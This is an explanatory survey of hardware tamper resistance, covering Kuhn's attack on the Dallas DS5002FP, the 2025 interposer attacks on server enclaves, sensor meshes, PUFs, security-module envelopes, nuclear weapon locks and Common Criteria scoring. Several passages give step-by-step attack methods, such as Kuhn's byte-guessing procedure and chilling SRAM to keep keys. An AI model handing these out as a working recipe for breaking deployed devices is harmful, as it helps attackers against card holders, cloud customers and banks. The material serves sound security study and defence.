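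The flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Roche believes it affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own cryptographic software, including newer designs, though Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Infineon prepared a corrected version of the software with a longer mask, but most chips already in use, including those in YubiKeys, can't receive it. NinjaLab lists every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 as vulnerable. From May 2024, new ones came with software that Yubico wrote itself.

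A YubiKey's owner has no reason to attack it, but owners of other products that contain these chips might. Some electronic passports use such a signature to prove that the chip is not a copy, so an owner who wanted a duplicate could have a motive. Roche thought these passports might be vulnerable but did not test any.

### Kuhn's attack on the Dallas DS5002FP

The attacks so far target secrets that stay inside one chip, but some systems needed more memory than a small security chip could hold. Their designers put the program and data in an ordinary memory chip alongside it and relied on bus encryption. The processor encrypts every byte before writing it to the outside memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so somebody who reads the memory or the wires between the chips sees only encrypted data.

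The Dallas Semiconductor DS5002FP, a successor to the DS5000, worked this way in payment terminals and pay-TV decoders. Each chip kept its own encryption key in a battery-powered register, and an external alarm could erase the key through a self-destruct pin. One version had an extra metal layer to stop probing needles. The chip also encrypted the addresses and made random dummy reads to confuse anyone watching the wires. Dallas claimed in the data sheet, which Analog Devices now publishes, that learning anything about the memory's contents would take "a massive effort". A European signals agency called the Dallas chips the most secure on general sale.

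Anderson and Kuhn describe how Kuhn defeated the processor's memory encryption. The data cipher encrypted each byte separately and mixed the byte's address into the key, so at any one address it amounted to a table of 256 entries pairing each encrypted byte with a plain one. Kuhn could use the processor itself to work out these tables, so he did not need the key.

He looked for an instruction that would produce a visible result. The processor had one, three bytes long, for sending a constant value to an output port. The first byte means "write a constant", the second names the port, and the third is the constant. Kuhn did not know how to encrypt any of them, so he guessed:

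1. His circuit reset the processor and let it run until it was about to fetch a particular instruction. The circuit then supplied bytes of Kuhn's choosing in place of those from the memory chip. The processor decrypted them, carried out whatever instruction resulted, and Kuhn's computer watched the port.
2. Two unknown bytes have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible combinations. The circuit could try over 300 a second, so going through all of them took about 3.6 minutes at most. When he had the right pair, the port showed a value that depended on the third byte.
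3. He kept that pair and tried all 256 values for the third byte. The port showed each one decrypted, which gave him the complete table for the third address in less than a second.
4. To get the table for the fourth address, he put a one-byte instruction that did nothing in front of the other three bytes, which moved them all along by one place. The port's name now sat at the third address, and he already had that table. He had to guess only the first two bytes.

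The search in step 4 could have taken up to another 65,536 tries. Kuhn typically needed fewer than 2,500, or about eight seconds, because any one-byte instruction would work in the first position as long as it did not interfere with the next instruction. That is about the number to expect if roughly one byte value in ten decrypts to a harmless instruction.

Each table he completed left less to guess, so after the first few addresses almost the only work was the 256 tries for each new table. At 300 tries a second, 100 more addresses would take about a minute and a half. He could then use these tables to encrypt a short program of his own and feed it to the processor. The program sent everything in the memory and the special registers out through the port, decrypted.

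Another instruction, such as one that combines the constant with the value already on the port, could have produced a similar pattern in step 2, so Kuhn had to confirm his guess with further tests. Anderson and Kuhn say that the real attack was somewhat more complicated than their outline. It yielded all the secrets of some deployed pay-TV access systems built around the chip and broke a code lock that Germany's information security agency had set as a challenge.

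Kuhn built the circuit from parts costing less than $100, attached it with a clip that cost about $200, and used a normal personal computer. He developed the attack in under three months in a student laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg.

Kuhn's attack worked mainly because the processor could not tell whether the bytes it received were the ones it had written, so it ran whatever they decrypted to. The Dallas engineers had defended the chip against people who would read its memory or put needles on its circuits, but Kuhn did neither. He did not find a fault in the cipher either, although he and Anderson suspected that it had some. They noted that a stronger cipher would not have stopped this attack. The one-byte blocks did matter, because an attacker can try all 256 values at each address, whereas an eight-byte block has 2⁶⁴ possible values.

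### Encrypted memory in server processors

Servers also keep their main memory outside the processor, and many server processors now encrypt it to protect customers who rent computers from a cloud company. A customer's program can run in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operating system can't read. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement that it is running the program the customer asked for. Intel's enclave systems are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers one for its graphics processors. The cloud company is the holder here, and according to the Belgian university KU Leuven, these systems are meant to shield data even from the cloud company.

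In 2025, two teams, one in the United States and one in Europe, independently defeated the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of server processors by putting a small circuit board, an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes that their papers appeared within days of each other. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, traced both attacks to encrypted memory without integrity or freshness, protections that the DS5002FP also lacked. Integrity lets a processor detect that somebody has altered its memory, and freshness lets it also detect that somebody has put back an old value that was once genuine.

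The European attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and its interposer cost less than €50. At first the board passes every signal through unchanged, so the computer's startup checks find nothing wrong. Later a small controller on the board alters some of the address signals so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cell. An attacker can then use one address to save or replace encrypted data that the enclave keeps at the other. He can't read the data, but the processor, which encrypted it, will decrypt it even when it is out of date or in the wrong place.

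With the Battering RAM attack, researchers could read and write any memory in an SGX enclave and falsify the attestation of a virtual machine under SEV-SNP, according to Keysight. The attack affects servers with DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers had earlier broken AMD's protection with an attack called BadRAM, which needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The manufacturers responded to BadRAM with firmware changes. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the summary of a talk on both attacks, explains that Battering RAM gets past those defences because it redirects addresses while the machine is running.

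Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the American attack, WireTap. Their equipment cost about $1,000 and recorded traffic on the memory bus without altering it. The processor encrypts a given value at a given address the same way every time. Modern ciphers work on 16-byte blocks, so nobody could compile a complete table as Kuhn did, but some data can take only a few values. As Intel describes it, the researchers built a dictionary that matched the encrypted forms of such data to their values. They could then obtain the key SGX uses to sign attestations.

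An attestation key is more valuable than the data in a single enclave. An attacker who steals one can sign statements that look exactly like those of a genuine enclave, much as a pay-TV pirate can clone a card. A customer who accepts these statements may send confidential data to an unprotected machine.

Both attacks worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. The newer DDR5 is faster and harder to tap, but about a month later, in late October 2025, the American team published TEE.fail, which applied WireTap's method to it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack is cheap, takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel and access to the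 memory sockets. An intruder in the data centre might find that difficult, but the cloud company already controls the kernel of its own machines.

Intel replied that the researchers had assumed an adversary with direct physical access to the hardware, and that its memory encryption was not designed to prevent such attacks. AMD took the same position. This describes the engineering fairly, and enclaves remain useful against intruders who work over a network. But it doesn't address the cloud provider's own staff, who can open the machine. Customers have to rely on the provider's guards and procedures for protection against them.

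The manufacturers left freshness out to favour scalability, according to TechRadar's *Battering down the doors*. To recognise an old value, a processor must keep a record for every block of memory, stored where an attacker can't change it. A server with 512 gigabytes of memory has about 8 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so an eight-byte counter for each would take up 64 gigabytes, far too much to keep on the chip. A designer can store the counters in ordinary memory, protected by layers of checksums with only the topmost on the chip, but the processor then has to do extra work on its reads and writes. A pay-TV card faced a smaller version of the same problem when it had nowhere durable to keep a message counter.

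Intel also pointed to an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors as extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. That mode can't stop someone who only records the traffic, since he changes nothing for the processor to detect. To stop him, the processor would have to encrypt the same value differently on each write and keep track of the writes so that it could decrypt the value later, which would bring back the overhead of the counters.

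## Defences inside the chip and around it

Smartcard designers can put defences only on the chip itself, and most work only while the attacker supplies power. Designers of a bank's security module can also wrap the circuits in an alarmed envelope with its own battery. Pirates kept breaking into pay-TV cards, but a Cambridge team that attacked IBM's best-known module between 2000 and 2005 never got through its envelope.

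### Sensor meshes

In 1995 the chipmaker STM introduced a shield for smartcard chips, a sensor line in the top metal layer that zigzagged between grounded lines. According to Anderson's textbook chapter, the chip tested the line on power-up and overwrote its keys if the line was broken or shorted to a neighbour.

Kömmerling and Kuhn found design mistakes in commercial meshes. On the ST16SF48A, the bus extended several micrometres past the edge of the mesh, where an attacker could easily put a needle on it. The chip's sensor line ran alongside power and ground lines. Kömmerling and Kuhn point out in their conference slides that some of these lines supplied nothing underneath, so an attacker could cut them with a laser and reach the circuits through the gap.

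They considered the response to a breach the most serious flaw. A broken mesh only set a flag in a register, and the card's program had to check the flag and erase the memory. Attackers commonly read the memory by disabling the circuit that interprets instructions, which also stopped the program meant to erase it.

A well-made mesh forced the attacker to use better tools. He could hold the sensor line at its normal voltage with a needle, though Anderson calls this fragile. Other manufacturers used several sensor lines and sent real signals through them, so an attacker who cut the lines had to repair them. With a focused ion beam (FIB), he could drill between the lines, or cut a window in the mesh and lay new metal around it to reconnect the cut lines. He could do this with the chip switched off, when the mesh could not respond. Some manufacturers added hard coatings of silicon carbide or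 boron nitride, which made the FIB operator work slowly to avoid a build-up of electric charge that could damage the chip.

Kömmerling and Kuhn rated meshes among the more effective obstacles to microprobing. A good mesh makes probing by hand difficult. Its pattern also remains visible in the lower layers after etching, which hampers software that reconstructs the circuit.

### False alarms

Cards had to work in cheap readers, which limited how sensitive their alarms could be. Attackers often slowed a card's clock because an electron beam tester could then follow the whole bus. They could also stop the clock after a chosen number of ticks and examine the program one step at a time.

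Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of card processors with a sensor that detected a slow clock. The clock often fluctuates wildly for a moment when a reader switches a card on, and this caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the sensor. Application programmers could still turn it on, but few did, and those who tried found that their cards became unreliable. Many cards therefore remained open to slow-clock attacks despite having the sensor.

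Kömmerling and Kuhn designed a clock sensor that was harder to fool or remove. It would trigger if the clock signal had not changed for, for example, 0.5 microseconds. An evenly timed clock would then have to run at 1 megahertz or faster, whereas an electron beam tester becomes convenient below 100 kilohertz. When the sensor triggered, the chip would also immediately ground its bus and registers, because the tester could otherwise read the voltages left on them.

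An attacker could cut out an ordinary sensor with a laser, so Kömmerling and Kuhn made their sensor part of the start-up sequence. When the reader sends a reset signal, the chip slows its own clock, which sets off the sensor. Only the sensor can reset the processor, which does not run without that reset. They expected that an attacker would need a large number of focused ion beam (FIB) edits to get round this.

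Other sensors checked whether the chip's passivation layer was still in place, or detected light under an opaque coating. Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that cards often left such sensors unused. In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that the sensors were of little use because attackers could easily bypass them.

### An unpredictable clock

An attacker who times a glitch, or compares many recordings of the supply current, relies on the card doing the same thing at the same moment in every run. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, a statistical method for extracting keys from such recordings. According to Anderson, all the smartcards then on the market were highly vulnerable to it, and the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures.

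Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed a clock that the attacker cannot predict. A generator on the chip produces a random bit at each tick of the reader's clock, and the processor uses this string of bits as its own clock signal. Each bit differs from the one before it half the time, and a full clock cycle takes two changes, one up and one down. On average, the processor therefore completes one cycle for every four ticks. The probability that it has completed exactly n cycles after c ticks is:

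p(n, c) = 2⁻ᶜ · [C(c, 2n) + C(c, 2n+1)] ≈ √(8/(πc)) · exp(−(8/c)·(n − c/4)²)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of c. The formula counts strings with either 2n or 2n+1 changes, because one leftover change does not complete a cycle.

After 1,000 ticks the card has completed 250 cycles on average, and the probability that it has completed between 200 and 300 is above 1 − 10⁻⁹. A pay-TV designer can therefore check that the card will deliver each control word in time. But even the most likely count, 250, has a probability of only about 5 per cent, so a glitch fired at a fixed moment hits the intended cycle at most about once in 20 attempts. This uncertainty slows down an attacker who can reset the card and try again, but doesn't stop him. It is a bigger obstacle if he has to align thousands of recordings.

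The random clock makes the processor slower, though most cards already divided the reader's clock internally. The processor must also keep drawing current while its clock pauses, for example by sending random values over the bus, so that an attacker can't see the pauses in the supply current. Kömmerling and Kuhn also suggested a processor with two or more sets of registers that switches between tasks at random after each instruction. They presented both ideas as designs and reported no attempts to break them.

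### Program counters, test circuits and scattered gates

Pirates could read a card's whole memory because its program counter stepped through every address unless a jump interrupted it. Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed replacing the usual 16-bit counter with a 16-bit segment register, S, and a 7-bit offset, O. The processor fetches instructions from address S + O and increases only O as the program runs. A jump loads its destination into S and sets O back to zero. If O reaches its maximum without a jump, the processor resets.

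An attacker who disabled the jumps could then read about 128 bytes of a memory that might hold 65,536, and no simple change to the circuit would give him more. Programmers would need only a tool that inserts a jump wherever the program would otherwise run too far.

Hitachi's H8/300 family of processors badly needed such protection. Anderson writes that they executed only simple instructions without jumps if the top line of the 16-bit bus stayed at 1. An attacker could cause this by shooting that line with a laser, then easily read out the memory.

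The restricted program counter doesn't protect against misuse of the card's own loops. A routine that copies a table of data keeps its own count, and Kömmerling and Kuhn expected attackers to disturb a bus line with a needle to make the routine run past the end of the table.

Kömmerling and Kuhn also wanted manufacturers to put essential parts of the test circuit in the path of the saw that separates the chips, a strip 80 to 200 micrometres wide. Alternatively, a manufacturer could put each chip's test connections on the neighbouring chip, so that the saw would cut them all. A focused ion beam can bridge a blown fuse, but it cannot restore a circuit that is no longer on the chip. They listed this among the cheapest countermeasures, and it can't cause false alarms.

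By 2010, attackers could no longer recognise the processor and bus of most security chips under a microscope, because design software scattered the gates across the chip in a style called glue logic. An attacker could still pay a laboratory to reconstruct the whole circuit. In 2020 Anderson reported that Chinese firms charged 30 cents a gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip with 100,000 gates. The customer could then run the circuit in a simulator without understanding it in detail.

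### Why a card cannot erase its keys

Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned attack with a focused ion beam (FIB). Because a card has no battery, an attacker can disable its alarm before switching it on, and can learn how the alarm works from other cards of the same type.

In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods found an automated way to read the stored charge directly from the back of the chip with a scanning electron microscope. According to Anderson, an attacker can now read the 256K of flash or EEPROM in a typical smartcard with about half a dozen wrong bits. The attacker still has to work out how the chip encrypts its memory, but can read the encrypted contents without switching the chip on.

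In their slides, Kömmerling and Kuhn called the smartcard form "probably unsuitable for strong tamper-resistance requirements" and recommended battery-backed RAM for pay-TV and copy protection. A battery-backed device stores its keys in static RAM (SRAM), which needs a small current to hold its contents, and erases them by cutting that current.

The battery that preserves keys in SRAM can be small. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn wrote that a 128-kilobyte SRAM chip needed less than a microamp at room temperature, which a small lithium cell could easily supply for a decade. Ten years at one microamp comes to about 88 milliamp-hours. But an alarm that runs continuously drains the same battery, and the keys are lost when the battery runs out.

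Keeping keys in battery-backed memory also gives little protection without good tamper detection, as Gerlinsky showed when he removed the DigiCipher 2 chip from its set-top box with the keys intact.

### Wire, epoxy and membranes

IBM developed an early envelope with an alarm for µABYSS, a security module of the mid-1980s. Its engineers tested how easy several designs were to penetrate and manufacture, including conducting lines on glass and sheets of piezoelectric material, which produces a voltage under pressure. They chose nichrome wire 80 micrometres thick and wrapped four layers of it around the processor, memory, sensors and battery. They embedded everything in hard epoxy containing silica, which made it difficult to machine and more likely to crack under a laser. If an attacker broke the wire, the module erased its keys.

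An attacker could avoid breaking the wire by working slowly. Anderson explains that the attacker could sandblast the epoxy until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around them. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) lists other ways to remove the covering, including a slow, steady drip of water, which cuts through many materials given enough time. Weingart also thought that a dexterous attacker with a knife could do much better than people might expect. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose the battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, which was protected by wires in epoxy.

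IBM's later 4758 module had a membrane instead of loose wire. Four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through this urethane sheet, which IBM embedded in a chemically similar material. According to Anderson, an attacker who cut into it would struggle even to find the conductors, let alone connect a bypass. An aluminium shield inside the membrane blocked radio emissions that might have revealed what the module was doing.

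Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe how IBM had the 4758 tested. They could not guarantee that the module would have enough energy in every attack to overwrite its keys, so they kept the keys in SRAM, which the module could erase quickly by cutting the power and connecting the supply line to ground.

A government-approved independent laboratory tried as many physical attacks as it could on IBM's 4758, which became the first device to receive the highest certificate under the US standard. No alarm can detect holes of every size, so IBM, the laboratory and the standards agency NIST had to agree on the largest hole that could go undetected, based on the best drilling technology of the time.

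Smith and colleagues worked for IBM, but outsiders had no more success against the hardware. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a physical attack. They did find flaws in the banking software that most of its users ran. A programmer with access to the host computer could send the module a series of commands that made it output PINs or keys. Other manufacturers' modules had similar problems. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune used a software fault to load their own firmware into a Gemalto module and download all its secrets.

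An attack can also be faster than the alarm. Weingart noted that shaped explosive charges penetrate at up to 25,000 feet (7.6 kilometres) a second, so they can travel a centimetre in just over a millionth of a second. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers proposed locks for AI processors, puts the response time of active sensing at about a millisecond. Weingart thought that if the charge destroyed the erasing circuit before it could erase the memory, the attacker would have between a few seconds and a minute to restore power to the memory.

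### Memory without power

According to Anderson and Kuhn, low-power SRAM chips hold data reliably for many seconds after losing power at room temperature, and cooling them with liquid nitrogen or helium extends this to minutes or even hours. An attacker could therefore chill a module, cut through its alarm and reconnect the memory before the keys faded.

Old keys can also leave a lasting trace in memory. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When somebody switched its memory back on, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits returned to the values of the old keys. In a 56-bit key, that would leave five or six wrong bits. A computer could easily try all of the roughly 37 million ways to choose up to six bits out of 56. Weingart warned that X-rays could also burn the contents into the memory, so that erasing them no longer worked.

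Better modules erase their keys if they detect radiation or extreme cold. But aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, which can trigger the alarm in transit, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. If the alarm tolerates −40 °C, an attacker can cool the module almost to that point without setting it off, and Weingart found that just below freezing, memory starts to retain data after losing power.

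Manufacturers can't rely on testing one batch of memory. Anderson warns that a module may pass with one make of chip and fail with the same make a year later. Military equipment has to survive an even wider temperature range, from −55 to +155 °C. Some military devices destroy their memory chips with a thermite charge inside a steel can.

### Keys from manufacturing differences

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, makes a key from small differences between chips of the same design, so the chip doesn't need to store one. When an SRAM cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on slight imbalances between its transistors. Many cells settle the same way every time. The chip can read a group of cells at startup, correct the few that vary, and use the result as a key to encrypt the rest of its memory. Anderson writes that PUFs began to appear in significant numbers of low-cost chips during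 the 2010s, as well as in more expensive FPGAs.

Some chips encrypt their flash memory with a key derived from a physically unclonable function (PUF), which relies on small manufacturing differences between chips. An attacker who reads the flash memory gets only encrypted data. But the running chip has to read the PUF to use the key, so the attacker can still probe the key on the bus or work it out by causing faults. The manufacturer also has little control over the differences that produce the key, because chip factories try to eliminate them. A change in the production process can suddenly make a PUF insecure.

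Researchers also wanted PUFs that could accept a huge number of different inputs, called challenges, and give unpredictable responses. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a chain of switches, and a circuit at the end sets the response according to which arrives first. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, which changes the signals' paths, so a chain of 64 switches has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

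Each signal's travel time is the sum of the delays in the switches, so a few numbers for each switch determine all the answers. An attacker who has recorded enough answers can estimate those numbers and predict the rest. Designers therefore combined several chains and reported only whether an odd or even number of them gave a 1.

Anderson says that Fatemeh Ganji, Shahin Tajik and Jean-Pierre Seifert showed that machine learning could model these circuits too. With Heiko Lohrke and Christian Boit, they also used a laser to disable some of the chains, which let them learn the others more quickly. A program that gives the same answers as the chip can impersonate it, even though these attacks don't produce a physical copy.

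### Envelopes without a battery

In 2000 Oliver and Fritz Kömmerling proposed adding metal fibres to a chip's packaging and measuring the packaging's properties to generate a key. The chip would encrypt its contents with this key. Drilling into the packaging would change its properties and therefore the key, even if the chip had no power.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes an enclosure that protects a whole module. A mesh of electrodes surrounds the device, and small manufacturing differences give each mesh its own pattern of capacitance. The device measures this pattern when it starts and uses it to calculate the key that unlocks its other keys. It is difficult to make the key change when the mesh is damaged but stay the same through ordinary changes in the environment. One such cover is made with standard flexible circuit boards. Its developers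 tested 115 specimens and subjected the design to physical attacks and environmental tests.

A cover of this kind protects a module that is switched off, but a running module has already decrypted its secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that generating a key from a PUF might take seconds, so it recommends adding a faster alarm.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tried to protect an entire computer without wrapping it in a mesh. They put antennas inside a metal case and monitored how radio waves travelled between them. A needle pushed into the case changes the pattern of reflections. They tested the system with a robot that lowered medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, it detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick inserted at least 16 millimetres. In a running server, where fans and temperature changes disturbed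 the signal, it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres over 10 days.

The server case was only 90 millimetres high, so 40 millimetres is almost half its height. Staat and colleagues also noted that antennas may not cover every part of a case. Their system needs a battery, and the computer must treat any loss of power as an attack. Unlike a sealed mesh, the system lets technicians open the case for repairs and then reset the alarm.

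Another experimental design, the inertial security module, spins a mesh around the computer so that an attacker can't hold a tool against it. Motion sensors set off the alarm if he stops the rotation.

Commercial modules in 2021 still used older methods. Staat and colleagues mention the IBM 4767, a successor to the 4758, which had a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. The module behind Amazon's key management service had a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that erased the keys if somebody tampered with it. Early banking modules had similar lid switches, and Amazon likewise kept its modules in its own buildings.

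Batteries were still in use in 2025, when *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggested exploring physically unclonable functions (PUFs) to replace them. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) proposed packaging made of materials that permanently change shape when somebody tampers with them, even if the device has no power. An inspector could then see the damage.

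## Anderson and Kuhn's conclusion, custody, and how resistance is rated

In November 1996, Anderson and Kuhn presented their paper on tamper resistance at a workshop on electronic commerce in Oakland, California, where it won the best paper award. Companies were then introducing electronic wallets, and most of these systems kept global secrets in shopkeepers' terminals. Anderson and Kuhn warned that it was "imprudent to assume" that anybody could keep a chip's design, or the information stored in it, from a capable and motivated opponent. A senior agency official who read an early draft told them that nobody could keep chip contents from such an opponent, and that a designer could at most impose cost and delay.

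### Experiments and unnamed sources

Anderson and Kuhn had done some of the experiments themselves. They had exposed a working smartcard processor, and Kuhn had extracted the secrets of pay-TV systems built around the DS5002FP. These repeatable experiments showed that those products could be broken.

Anderson and Kuhn drew on published work by others to describe attackers with better equipment. IBM, for example, had developed a way to read a running chip's signals without removing its passivation layer. The operator places a crystal of lithium niobate over the part of the chip to be read. The chip's voltage changes how the crystal bends light, so an ultraviolet laser passing through the crystal can follow a 5-volt signal at up to 25 megahertz, about seven times the normal clock speed of a smartcard. Anderson and Kuhn cited an article for the method, but gave no source for their claims that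 well-funded laboratories routinely used it to recover keys, that pay-TV pirates used focused ion beams, and that an American chipmaker had reverse-engineered the Clipper chip.

The official's remark about cost and delay and a similar opinion from a senior scientist at a leading chipmaker were both reported anonymously and without examples. Both people were probably well placed to know, but official opinion could be wrong, as the signals agency's praise for the Dallas chips had shown. The claim has more support now than in 1996, because researchers have since published attacks on much better chips. But it covers every chip, so a list of broken ones cannot prove it.

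By 2020 Anderson judged that the best cryptographic modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack, and that attackers defeat them only through insecure software or insecure devices connected to them. Those modules have batteries and alarms, and banks keep them in guarded rooms.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

Anderson and Kuhn also examined how far the people with the most to lose trusted tamper-resistant devices. They used open sources to piece together how the United States protects its nuclear weapons.

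After the Cuban missile crisis, officials feared that a local commander under pressure might start a war, or that an ally might seize American weapons on its own soil, where US forces had only token control of them. About 7,000 of these weapons were then in countries from Turkey to Germany, and President Kennedy ordered the military to bring them under positive control or withdraw them.

The Department of Energy was already developing safety devices that armed a weapon only after sensing conditions peculiar to its use. An artillery shell had to undergo an acceleration of 20,000 times gravity, and a missile warhead had to experience weightlessness. Demolition charges met no such distinctive conditions, because soldiers would carry them to the target by jeep or by hand and set them off with a timer. The designers therefore gave the charges a secret arming code, which released a lock deep inside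 the weapon.

A technician who exposed the lock while replacing a power supply might learn the code, so the designers gave each small batch of weapons its own code instead of using one global secret. But the president still had to be able to release the whole arsenal, or a chosen part of it, even if an attack had killed some of the commanders. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the solution was secret sharing, which splits a key so that a set number of people must combine their shares to rebuild it. To require any two of three officers, a designer can draw a straight line on a graph, make the key the height where the line crosses the vertical axis, and give each officer a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two officers can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

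The early lock was only a check, because the weapon already contained everything it needed to explode, so the lock's strength came from its position in the weapon. Anderson and Kuhn found no useful public information about the design of the later locks, known as PALs, but they learned that officials considered PALs sufficient only in the core of a large and complex weapon. Officials did not think they could keep a capable opponent out of a simple weapon, such as a demolition charge, so the military stores simple weapons in containers that sense intrusion.

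Both arrangements can ruin the weapon if a thief gets too far. Destroying the code always has priority, because planners assume that a renegade government would sacrifice several bombs and some of its technicians to get one working bomb. A pay-TV pirate who ruins a few cards to learn how to read the next one makes the same trade but loses far less.

The devices that hold the unlocking codes also destroy themselves. The military tested one carried on airborne command posts, and chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion. Programmers then rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart on the chip.

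The military backs up these mechanisms with rival laboratories that try to defeat them, soldiers who guard the weapons and the control devices, unannounced inspections, and examinations that staff may have to retake at any hour. Anderson and Kuhn inferred that military agencies have limited confidence in tamper-resistant devices, especially portable ones. The guards are weak evidence for this, since the plutonium in a weapon is worth stealing even if the thief can't fire the weapon. The sensing containers are better evidence, because officials added them where they could not bury the lock deeply enough.

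### A seismometer in concrete

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access, and both came from arms control. One was for sensors to verify the SALT II missile treaty, but those sensors never entered service. The other was used, and held seismometers for checking compliance with nuclear test bans. The monitored country has the seismometers on its own territory and may want to falsify their readings.

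Engineers fitted the seismometers in a steel tube, put it down a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The assembly is so solid that anyone trying to reach the instruments is fairly likely to disturb them, and they record the disturbance. Inspectors also make surprise visits. The package does not have to keep the host country out, because the other country only needs to learn of the interference.

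Anderson and Kuhn drew two rules for systems that face funded organisations. The web version of their paper omits both, but they appear in the PDF:

- If the aim is only to detect tampering with some probability, as in treaty verification, the designer can allow unsupervised access, provided the construction is massive and inspectors can make challenge visits.
- If the aim is to prevent the loss of a key with near certainty, as with firing codes, "we had better use explosives and we had better also guard the device".

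A smartcard meets neither set of conditions. It has no room for explosives or massive construction, and a broadcaster can't post guards or send inspectors to millions of homes.

### Planning for some devices to fall

Anderson and Kuhn thought the kind of protection used for nuclear weapons was orders of magnitude more expensive and inconvenient than even a major bank would tolerate. They advised commercial designers to ensure that the loss of a moderate number of cards or terminals would not be disastrous. Electronic wallets needed a way to keep working after somebody extracted the global secret from a terminal, for instance by reconciling every payment and circulating lists of bad cards, as credit card companies did. Public-key cryptography could reduce the global secrets to a few heavily protected certification keys. But they warned that public-key systems had their own problems, and that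 most security failures came from simple blunders.

Anderson and Kuhn also wanted manufacturers to submit products to hostile testing. Banks resisted the idea, while makers of prepayment electricity meters were beginning to accept it. In pay-TV, pirates did this testing after the companies had issued the cards.

In 2002 a contributor to a cryptography mailing list claimed that designers could make devices as tamper-resistant as the threat and the value at stake required. Perry Metzger replied that this was a hope, not an engineering reality. The designer has to make a break cost more than it would earn the attacker, at a price the owner can afford. Schoen (2002), in *Limitations of limitations on RE/tampering*, thought the available tools favoured reverse engineers in most cases, but noted that a device with its own power supply could at least try to detect an examination.

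Metzger's condition is hard to meet when every card holds the same secret, because the broadcaster pays for extra protection on every card while the pirate pays for only one successful attack.

### Cost and delay as a score

Under the Common Criteria scheme, certification laboratories look for ways to attack a chip and score the effort each one needs, including cost and time. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the method used for such chips by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is a February 2025 draft of the version dated 16 December 2025, which ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) now lists as applicable.

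The laboratory scores each attack twice, once for identification (inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another chip). ENISA assumes that a different person repeats the attack, following the inventor's step-by-step instructions. It notes that this is the worst case, since rival criminals may not share what they know.

The score depends on six factors:

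- Time is the number of hours, weeks or months the attack takes.
- Expertise runs from layman through proficient, meaning somebody who can follow an existing procedure, to expert, meaning somebody who can devise or adapt an attack or operate a very complex tool.
- Knowledge of the chip runs from public information to secrets that only a few of the manufacturer's employees hold.
- Samples are the chips the attacker needs.
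- Equipment counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000 to buy, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that.
- Open samples are special versions of the product on which the laboratory can run its own software. A related category covers samples whose keys the laboratory knows.

The laboratory then adds up the points for both phases. A chip gets no rating if the attack scores below 16. A score of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers of basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. If the manufacturer disputes a score, the certification body decides.

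EU rules refer to the same scale. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) defines secure elements, the chips that hold payment and identity credentials, as having at least moderate-level protection. A draft European standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), covers chips at the moderate and high levels.

### Scoring Tarnovsky's attack

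Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon SLE 66, with a focused ion beam (FIB) and a needle, is a worked example. The rating tables are 15 years newer than the attack, and two entries are guesses. These are that he had no confidential documents and the number of chips, which the blog post *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* (2010) gives only as "numerous".

| Factor | Inventing the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
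|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six months or more | 6 | About six hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge | Public information | 0 | Public information | 0 |
| Samples | 10 to 29 chips | 1 | One chip | 0 |
| Equipment | High-end FIB (bespoke) | 5 | High-end FIB (bespoke) | 6 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Does not apply | – |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **13** |

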